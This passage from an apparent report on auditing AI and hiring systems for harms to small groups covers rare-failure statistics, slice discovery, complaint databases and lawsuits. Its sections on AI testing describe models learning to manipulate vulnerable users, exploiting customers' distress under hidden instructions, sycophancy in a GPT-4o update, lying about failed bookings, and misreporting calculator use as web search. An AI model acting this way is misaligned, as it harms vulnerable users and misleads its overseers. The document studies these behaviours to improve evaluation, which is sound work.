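The other procedure flags groups with a disparity above a chosen size and limits the expected share of false flags. Cherian and Candès applied it to records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were unusually likely to receive a high-risk label. Earlier work had found this problem among Black defendants. They traced it mainly to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group under 25, an age pattern that an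 audit by race alone would have missed.

The guarantee on false flags assumes that no group's share is close to zero and that results vary within each group, so it does not cover a tool that rejects everyone in a group. The procedure would flag the 20 blind applicants, but like the Wald test, it would flag a group of three rejected applicants with the same confidence.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the resampling with a calculation that is several orders of magnitude faster. Its guarantees depend on the same two assumptions about group size and variation. The method also issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the test finds no significant disparity, so a tool could receive one because its groups were below the resolution limit. Cherian and Candès are more careful and certify a group only when the data show that its disparity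 is within the tolerance.

### Automated discovery of error-prone slices

Methods that check a family of groups require someone to define the family, whereas slice discovery looks for groups in the data. A pretrained model converts each image or text into a list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar numbers. Software then clusters the examples, often using the audited model's predictions as well, and the auditor checks which clusters contain many errors. This requires no demographic labels, but it is not guaranteed to find a given group.

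Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, searched for subgroups on which models that classify medical images perform poorly. In a test set of 68,496 images of skin lesions, they found a cluster of 738 images, about 1% of the total, on which the model was right only 5% of the time. On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% for some clusters and around 90% for most. Dividing patients by recorded characteristics such as age and sex revealed no gaps as large as these. The clusters did not match those characteristics, so the method found failures that a demographic audit would have missed but did not show which patients were at risk.

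Results on rare groups are mixed. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on a benchmark with known error-prone slices. For rare slices, the average share of a method's ten highest-ranked examples that belonged to the slice ranged from 18% to 61% across methods. These figures don't measure how often a method found a slice at all. The best method did better on rare slices than on slices caused by misleading correlations (47%), so rarity was not the only obstacle.

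The benchmark takes its correct answers from existing labels, so it can't measure how well the methods find groups that nobody has thought to label. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate its methods.

Slice discovery has minimum sizes too. Bissoto and colleagues always divided the data into 15 clusters, which would average 667 people each in a pool of 10,000 applicants. Yu and colleagues propose a method that reports a slice whose size the user chooses in advance. If the user chose 5%, the slice would contain 500 applicants, of whom at most 20 could be blind.

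Human judgment can make the search more efficient. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which software chooses errors to show a person, who says whether they belong to the same slice. When applied to toxic comment detection, the method achieved competitive accuracy for several slices with 2–10% of the available labels. A person can also help interpret the results, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that automatically discovered groups of patients may have no clear clinical meaning.

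For the memory game, an auditor could cluster applicants by how they played and compare the clusters' selection rates instead of errors. A cluster of people who never picked a card and never advanced would be a good reason to investigate, even if it mixed blind applicants with people who had lost interest. But this works only if the log includes applicants who could not start the game. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a slice-discovery method for images, warns that statistical analysis may miss failures that are underrepresented in the data, and recommends combining automated search with human reasoning.

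## Rare failures in tests of AI models

Searching for harmed subgroups works only if the data contain some of the people harmed. Developers have the same problem when they test an AI model before release. They run it on a sample of inputs, count the bad responses, and infer how it will behave for everyone. A rare failure is a harmful behavior so infrequent across inputs or users that an ordinary test set may contain no instance of it. The model then gets a perfect result, and the developer has to decide how much this proves.

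### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all conversations, and a developer tests n conversations chosen at random. If the tests are independent of one another, then:

probability of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean result. By the usual 5% convention, the developer rules out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

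95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The same equation gives the resolution limit for hiring, with the rejection rate r in place of 1 − p. A developer needs 299 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%. When an employer advances 1% of applicants, the smallest testable group is also 299 applicants.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
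|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number of failures could be much lower or zero, but a developer who finds no failures in 1,000 tests can't rule out 300,000 of them.

Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial records no case of a side effect. The drug-safety article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If 10,000 test conversations of an AI model contain no failures and 20 of them are with blind users, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% for users overall but about 14% for blind users.

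Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails at rate p or at only half that rate. A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by:

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In a test of that size, a clean result is strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, because it divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. The same result does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate would pass them 77% of the time, so a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

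Even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds if the failure rate p is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence. A stricter scoring rule can help because it makes failures more common by counting borderline responses as failures, but the test then measures a milder kind of failure.

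All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand prompts written from one template may provide little more information than a single prompt.

### Spread-out and concentrated failures

A failure rate of 0.2% can describe very different harms. A model might have a 0.2% chance of failing in any conversation, whoever the user is, or it might fail every time for the 0.2% of users who are blind and never for anyone else.

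| | Every conversation has a 0.2% chance of failure | 0.2% of users experience failure every time |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Users with at least one failure | about 181,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures per affected user | 1.1 | 100 |
| Chance that testing 1,000 users once each finds nothing | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Chance that testing 10 users 100 times each finds nothing | 13.5% | 98% |

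Most people affected by the spread-out failure can try again, but the 2,000 affected by the concentrated failure can't use the model at all.

A test of 1,000 randomly chosen users, one conversation each, can't distinguish these cases. It has about a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no one from the 0.2% group. If it includes two members of the group and the model fails only them, the average score is still 99.8%. The same dilution hides blind applicants among disabled applicants.

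The last row of the table shows why the number of conversations can be misleading. Both tests involve 1,000 conversations, but when a failure depends on who the user is, 100 conversations with one person give no more information than one. In that case, n in the rule of three is the number of different users. If ten users are tested and none has a failure, the upper bound on the share of people for whom the model always fails is about 26%.

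Repeating a test after a failure can show whether the failure is spread across all users or concentrated in a few. If the model fails two of 1,000 users, the developer can run each of those two conversations ten more times. The failure would rarely recur if it were spread across all users, but would recur every time if it were concentrated in those two.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each.

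The wording of a request also made a large difference. The researchers had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for the rewording most likely to get a harmful response. This shows that a model's failure rate can depend heavily on details that a test writer might consider unimportant. The requests were all for harmful material, so the results don't show that users with unusual phrasing get worse service.

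### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

An ordinary test records only whether each response was harmful. A model may respond safely to every query in a test and still be much more likely to fail on some than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates an elicitation probability for each test query, which is the chance that the model's response shows a particular behavior. It then uses the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be in a much larger deployment.

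They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then rank the queries. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, predicts a simple pattern among the highest scores:

log(share of queries with at least this score) ≈ a × score + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries, they find the score at which the share is 1 in 100,000 and convert it back into a probability.

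Suppose that, according to the line, the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 1 in 10⁶ probability of producing a failure, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10⁴ probability. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of 2.67, or a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no failures, but the developer could still learn from it that a larger deployment is likely to include a query that often produces one.

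Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share was 72% across all the test and deployment sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

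Forecasts across all sizes were still wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful response would have required a huge number of samples.

Angell and colleagues developed a more efficient way to estimate that broader probability. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000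 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so most outside auditors couldn't use it on a commercial model.

### When the test set lacks a kind of input

Extrapolating from a test to deployment works only if the riskiest queries in deployment resemble the riskiest ones in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source and did not study what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions.

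Even a random sample from the right source can lack a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that forecasts of failure can then be much too low. They add that if a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can predict the rare failures. In the memory game, for instance, the scores of sighted applicants don't show whether the game works with a screen reader.

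One test of the forecasting method used real prompts that had been marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The target was the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

Their analysis separates three sources of error. Chance affects which inputs end up in the test set. The true pattern of the highest scores may not be a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of input that appears in deployment, the forecast is too low.

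Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore added a rule that blocks any direct push toward higher risk.

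Training with that rule reduced the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary training to reduce risk. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of about three.

These results are encouraging for models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. But the training needs a large collection that already includes the rare inputs. In the password experiment, the researchers generated the rare attacks themselves and made them 0.32% of the prompts. A developer can use this method to prepare for known kinds of rare input, but it offers no assurance about kinds that nobody has collected.

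### Models that learn to target vulnerable users

The failures described so far could arise because a developer overlooked some users, but training can also reward a model for treating a few users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to earn positive user ratings, such as a thumbs-up.

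The researchers had other language models play the users. In one scenario, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", reward the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest reward it for good advice. The gameable users' background descriptions imply that they are gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions imply independence.

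A chatbot can earn the most approval by encouraging gameable users and giving everyone else good advice, because each group would disapprove of the other treatment. The trained model did this even when only 2% of users were gameable, encouraging harmful behavior in those users and behaving appropriately with the other 98%. The researchers report that the effect did not depend on exactly how the descriptions of the two groups differed, and that it persisted when they didn't tell the model that the gameable users were gullible.

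Public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, did not reveal the problem. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the model scored no differently from the original model. Benchmark prompts rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behavior. Even a test on a random sample of these simulated users would find harmful responses in only about 2% of conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against relying on population-level statistics to detect it. They recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from training, which usually only the developer can do.

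Two attempts to prevent the behavior had limited success. In the first, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The therapy chatbot's benchmark scores improved, but it remained about as harmful. In the second, they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a scenario about booking travel it led to a subtler problem. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

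No real people took part, and the simulated users were much simpler than real ones. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it happens in commercial products. The effect appeared in several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although the researchers tested the 2% condition only with the therapy chatbot.

Later work found targeting in models without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants and gave each a hidden instruction to promote the option it would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer who said that money was extremely tight was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it used the customer's lack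 of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The researchers compared customers who disclosed a vulnerability with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. In the nine open-source models, the rate of exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers disclosed financial strain than when they said money was not an issue. The difference for emotional distress was 6.7 points.

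Customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better, by 3.4 points, than those who said they understood it. An auditor who checked only the least informed customers, guessing that they were most at risk, would have missed the problem.

Jiang and colleagues also trained software to recognize these replies. It identified exploitation correctly 79% of the time but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from its training data. An automated detector, like the tests it is supposed to improve, can therefore miss harms involving kinds of vulnerability that its developers did not include.

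### The GPT-4o update

A well-known commercial failure involved the same kind of feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The company's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

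OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The simulated therapy chatbot singled out vulnerable users, but OpenAI does not suggest that its model did.

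This failure was also not rare, and a larger sample would not have caught it. Many people enjoy agreement, so they rated some of the harmful behavior favorably. An A/B test with ten times as many users would have measured the same preference more precisely. The model violated a standard that OpenAI had already written. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a whole section of the company's specification for its models explained why they shouldn't be sycophantic. OpenAI had not turned that standard into a test that could stop a launch.

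OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over qualitative concerns, even when the metrics look good. That is sensible, but this one case can't show how much weight testers' impressions deserve. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a test that depends less on guessing what might go wrong, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, deletes the last response, and has the new model write a replacement. It then uses automated graders to look for known kinds of misbehavior and a separate search to look for new ones. After release, OpenAI checks its predictions against real use.

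Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 experiments on user feedback, also worked on this project. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analyzes about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. Predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases across several GPT-5 releases, the rate of one kind of prohibited content, such as sexual material, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for a test made of especially difficult prompts.

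The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, the latest of these models, was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and they expect to be able to reduce these differences.

Replaying conversations is a clear improvement for fairly common failures, but it can still miss rare ones. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

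The sample also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. So someone who mainly uses ChatGPT to read documents they can't see would hardly appear in it.

To protect privacy, OpenAI removes identifiers linked to users' accounts before analysis and publishes only overall rates. Readers therefore can't tell whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means occasional failures for many users or constant failures for a few. Employers that collect disability data face the same conflict between protecting privacy and checking small groups.

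### How far the comparison with hiring audits holds

Developers can collect evidence that employers can't. An employer checking last year's hiring may have only 20 blind applicants, with one result each. A developer can run a model as many times as the budget allows, repeat an input to find out whether a failure was a fluke, and measure how close the model comes to failing when it succeeds.

Many model failures are also easier to recognize than unfair hiring decisions. Employers reject qualified people for ordinary reasons all the time, so a single blind applicant's rejection doesn't stand out in the hiring data. A model that gives instructions for making a weapon has failed, no matter what it tells other users. Kaur points out that one reproduced failure can show that a model is capable of a harmful response, whereas a test that finds no failures is almost no evidence that the model is incapable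 of a rare one.

A single response can't reveal a harm that consists of a difference in treatment. One piece of bad advice to a customer in financial trouble doesn't show that a model targets such customers. To show that, Jiang and colleagues had to compare responses to vulnerable customers with responses to others, much as a hiring auditor compares selection rates.

Running more queries also helps only if the test can include the affected kind of case. If such cases make up a share s of the source the tests are drawn from, the chance that n independent tests include none of them is (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is 0.2%, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 5,000 reduces this chance from 13.5% to about 1 in 22,000. When s is zero, a sample of any size will miss them.

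A developer can add the missing test cases or deliberately search for failures, which is usually easier than finding more applicants. But someone first has to notice that the source of test cases is incomplete. A vendor that tested the memory game on a million simulated players who could all see the screen would learn no more about blind applicants than an employer that had never had one.

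## Individual cases and complaint records as evidence

The first blind applicant who tries the memory game finds out at once that it doesn't work with a screen reader. That applicant's complaint can show that a harm occurred and how, but it usually can't show how many other people were affected. If enough people report to one place, their reports can also support some statistical conclusions.

### What one case can establish

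How much a case proves depends on what it documents. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a memory game used in hiring excludes blind applicants or gives them the same chance as other applicants. A rejection letter is weak evidence of exclusion. If the employer rejects half of all applicants, a blind applicant would have a 50% chance of rejection under equal treatment and a 100% chance under exclusion, so the letter only doubles the odds of exclusion. If the employer rejects 90% of all applicants, the letter multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

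A recording in which the game runs while the applicant's screen reader stays silent is much stronger evidence. Suppose a faulty computer would cause this in 1% of sessions even if the game were accessible. The recording then makes the odds that the game excluded the applicant 100 times higher, regardless of other applicants' results. A second recording of the same problem on another computer would make a computer fault very unlikely.

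Knowing why a system failed one person can show who else it will fail. If a hiring game shows its cards as pictures without text descriptions, it will shut out anyone who depends on a screen reader, though the employer still has to find out how many applicants that is. The conclusion is narrower when the cause is peculiar to one person. For example, video software that misreads one autistic applicant's expression may read another's correctly.

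### A Deaf employee and a video interview

On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Public Justice and two other partners filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against the software company Intuit and HireVue, the vendor of the interview software (Public Justice, 2025). They filed it on behalf of D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman whom Intuit had turned down for a promotion.

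According to HR Dive's summary of the complaint, D.K. worked in customer service at Intuit and had to use HireVue's video interview platform to apply for a promotion. Proskauer's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* describes her allegations that some of the platform's audio lacked subtitles, that she asked for human captioning but did not get it, and that automated feedback after her rejection advised her to practice active listening. New England Biz Law Update (2025) reports that she had already told Intuit's accessibility team she was worried about how the platform would affect deaf applicants, and that HireVue has denied the allegations.

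Investigators could check most of D.K.'s complaint without finding another deaf applicant. They could establish whether the platform had subtitles, and the request for captioning and the feedback should exist in writing. If Intuit refused a reasonable accommodation, that could violate the ADA even if the software correctly recognized every word D.K. said.

It would be harder to prove that the software misunderstood D.K. and that she was denied the promotion as a result. The complaint cites research in which automatic speech recognition performed "ten times worse" for deaf and hard of hearing people and got roughly every other word wrong. These figures make the allegation plausible, but they are averages, and deaf people's speech varies a great deal. A transcript of D.K.'s interview, compared with the recording, would be better evidence.

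### One hundred rejections

Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers, relies much more on outcomes. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and that every employer rejected him.

A federal court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. It found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, according to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Mobley added detail, and in July the court let his disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

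The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains why Mobley's rejections were now enough. In an earlier case, a court had refused to infer a disparity from "a single data point", a driver's own termination. Judge Rita Lin compared Mobley's applications to more than 100 qualified people like him all being rejected by one employer. She also relied on signs of automation, such as a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

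Mobley's disability claim depends on his allegations that many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and that people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests and be screened out. At this stage a court takes a plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the tests had this effect.

One hundred rejections of one person are weaker statistical evidence than one rejection each of 100 people. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), Columbus' BIN 1230 reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance of an offer, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be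 about 1 in 2,700. But if the jobs he chose made offers to only 2% of applicants, the probability would be 13%.

Mobley's applications also were not independent, because he presumably used the same résumé and work history for all of them. That alone may make long runs of rejection common. In the pymetrics records, people who applied to four positions failed at all four about three times as often as chance would predict. Even if a tool repeatedly rejected Mobley for a reason unrelated to his qualifications, his results alone can't show whether the reason was his race, age, disability or something else about him.

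Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, makes a disability claim based on her history of asthma and cancer. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools use medical leave, interruptions in employment and signs of treatment and recovery, which they call "commonly correlated" with such conditions. This resembles the EEOC's example of a chatbot that rejects people with gaps in their work history. Judge Lin at first dismissed the claim, but HR Dive reports that she let it proceed in June 2026, after the plaintiffs had connected Hughes's rejections to this kind of screening. Mobley's claim also became stronger when the plaintiffs explained how the harm could happen.

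Workday denies all of this. In a statement to Allwork.Space, the company said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (*Landmark Workday Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination Can Proceed, Judge Rules*, 2026). The plaintiffs can't check this claim against Workday's own bias tests, because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

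In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes, including one for disability. Workday opposed this on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, arguing that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of them. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

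One of Workday's arguments shows a limit of volunteered testimony. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday points out that people report the same outcomes from both, rejection or silence. But people who got the job have little reason to join the lawsuit, so the declarations would describe rejections at both sets of employers whether or not the features were biased. The same outcomes would suggest that the features made little difference if the declarations came from a random sample of applicants.

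### Coding errors in Arkansas

In Arkansas, a few people's cases led to the discovery of errors that had affected hundreds. In 2016 the state replaced nurses with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) should receive. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

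Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of a group of people whose hours had fallen. The litigation let its lawyers see how the algorithm worked and revealed two errors. The vendor had installed a version that did not account properly for diabetes, and the software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. According to Lecher, the second error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours.

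Finding these errors did not require comparing disabled people with others, which would have been meaningless because everyone in the program was disabled. Once the lawyers knew the cause, the state could search for everyone with the same diagnosis to count the people affected.

The courts decided the state case on narrower grounds. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' care. A trial judge struck down the underlying rule in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice. Neither court found that the algorithm discriminated against anyone.

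### From reports to over-representation

D.K. and Mobley each had to find lawyers before anyone examined their experience. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose an incident database where individuals can report harm involving a particular system. The better-known catalogs of AI accidents instead collect newsworthy failures of many unrelated systems. The proposed method looks for groups that appear in the reports more often than expected for their size.

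The database needs the share of each group among everyone who used the system. It then compares this with the group's share of the reports:

over-representation = share of reports ÷ share of users

If blind people are 0.2% of applicants and 2% of those who report, they are over-represented by a factor of 10. The administrator chooses a factor β, such as 1.5, and tests whether the group's true share of reports is more than β times its share of applicants. The test does not require data on what happened to applicants who did not report.

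A shared complaint database can bring together reports from people whose cases are scattered across different employers' records. For example, if 20 blind applicants played the same hiring game when applying to ten different employers, all 20 could report to the same database.

### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator will want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so an administrator who repeats it after every report will eventually get one. Dai and colleagues instead use sequential tests, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the database.

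One of their tests works like a series of bets that a group is over-represented. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each report:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(x − βμ)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from a group member and 0 otherwise, μ is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. The method sets λ from earlier reports. If the group's true share of reports is no more than βμ, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An administrator who will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm can therefore check after every report and flag the group when the stake reaches 20. With several groups, the threshold becomes the number of groups divided by the accepted risk.

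When β is 1.5, βμ for blind applicants is 0.003. At the largest bet, a report from a blind applicant almost doubles the stake, and any other report lowers it by 0.3%. The bet starts at zero, so the first report from a blind applicant doesn't change the stake.

The other test counts the group's reports. After t reports in total, it flags the group if the count reaches:

tβμ + C × √[2.07 × t × ln(k(2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α)]

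The first term is the largest number expected without excess over-representation, and the second is a margin that allows for chance and repeated checking. In the margin, k is the number of groups and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. Setting C to ½ gives an exact guarantee, while √[βμ(1 − βμ)] gives a smaller margin that is reliable only when there are many reports.

The choice makes a large difference to a small group. The table assumes that the administrator tests only blind applicants, accepts a 5% risk and has received 100 reports.

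| Test | Reports from blind applicants needed |
|---|---|
| Count, approximate guarantee | 3 |
| Betting | about 6 |
| Count, exact guarantee | 20 |

The last test would require a report from every blind applicant in the pool. Its margin would suit a group that makes up half of all reports but is far too wide for one that makes up 0.3%. The approximate version has the opposite weakness, because without a minimum number of reports, one blind applicant among the first 20 people to report would trigger it. Dai and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 25 reports for this version in one experiment and 50 in another.

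Smaller groups also take longer to flag than equally harmed larger ones. Suppose disabled applicants as a whole make up 10% of reports and blind applicants make up 1%, and both groups are over-represented by a factor of five. At the largest bet, the stake for disabled applicants would typically reach 20 after about 75 reports, and the stake for blind applicants after about 760. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that both of their tests find the larger of two equally harmed groups first.

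### Converting reports into risk

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members are more willing to report. These two explanations multiply:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the same figure for all users. The reports alone don't determine either figure, but an upper limit on relative reporting gives a lower limit on relative risk. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4.

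A group can be so over-represented in reports that its members' greater tendency to report harm doesn't fully explain it. Suppose an advocacy group's appeal has made blind people five times as likely as others to report the same harm. If ten of the first 100 reports came from blind applicants, the betting test would flag that group even with β set to 7.5. Dividing 7.5 by five to account for the difference in reporting would still leave a relative risk of at least 1.5.

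Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the share of a group that suffered harm. This requires assumptions about two reporting rates, one for members who were harmed and one for those who were not, each measured against the average reporting rate for all users. If a and b are these two relative rates, and a is larger, then:

share of the group harmed ≥ (β − b) ÷ (a − b)

For example, suppose the test flags a group at a β of 1.5, harmed members report at twice the average rate, and the others report at the average rate. Then at least half the group must have been harmed. This minimum depends heavily on the rate assumed for harmed members. If they report at six times the average rate, it falls to a tenth of the group.

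### Young men and the COVID-19 vaccine

Dai and colleagues tested the method on a harm that is now known. COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. The United States keeps a database of suspected vaccine side effects. Patients may report to it, and doctors and manufacturers must report some events. The researchers ran their tests on the 2021 reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived.

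The analysis compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% risk of at least one false alarm. Each entry in the table gives the number of reports before the test flagged the group and the date of the last report.

| Test and threshold | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate, β = 2 | 34 (February 22) | 256 (May 10) |
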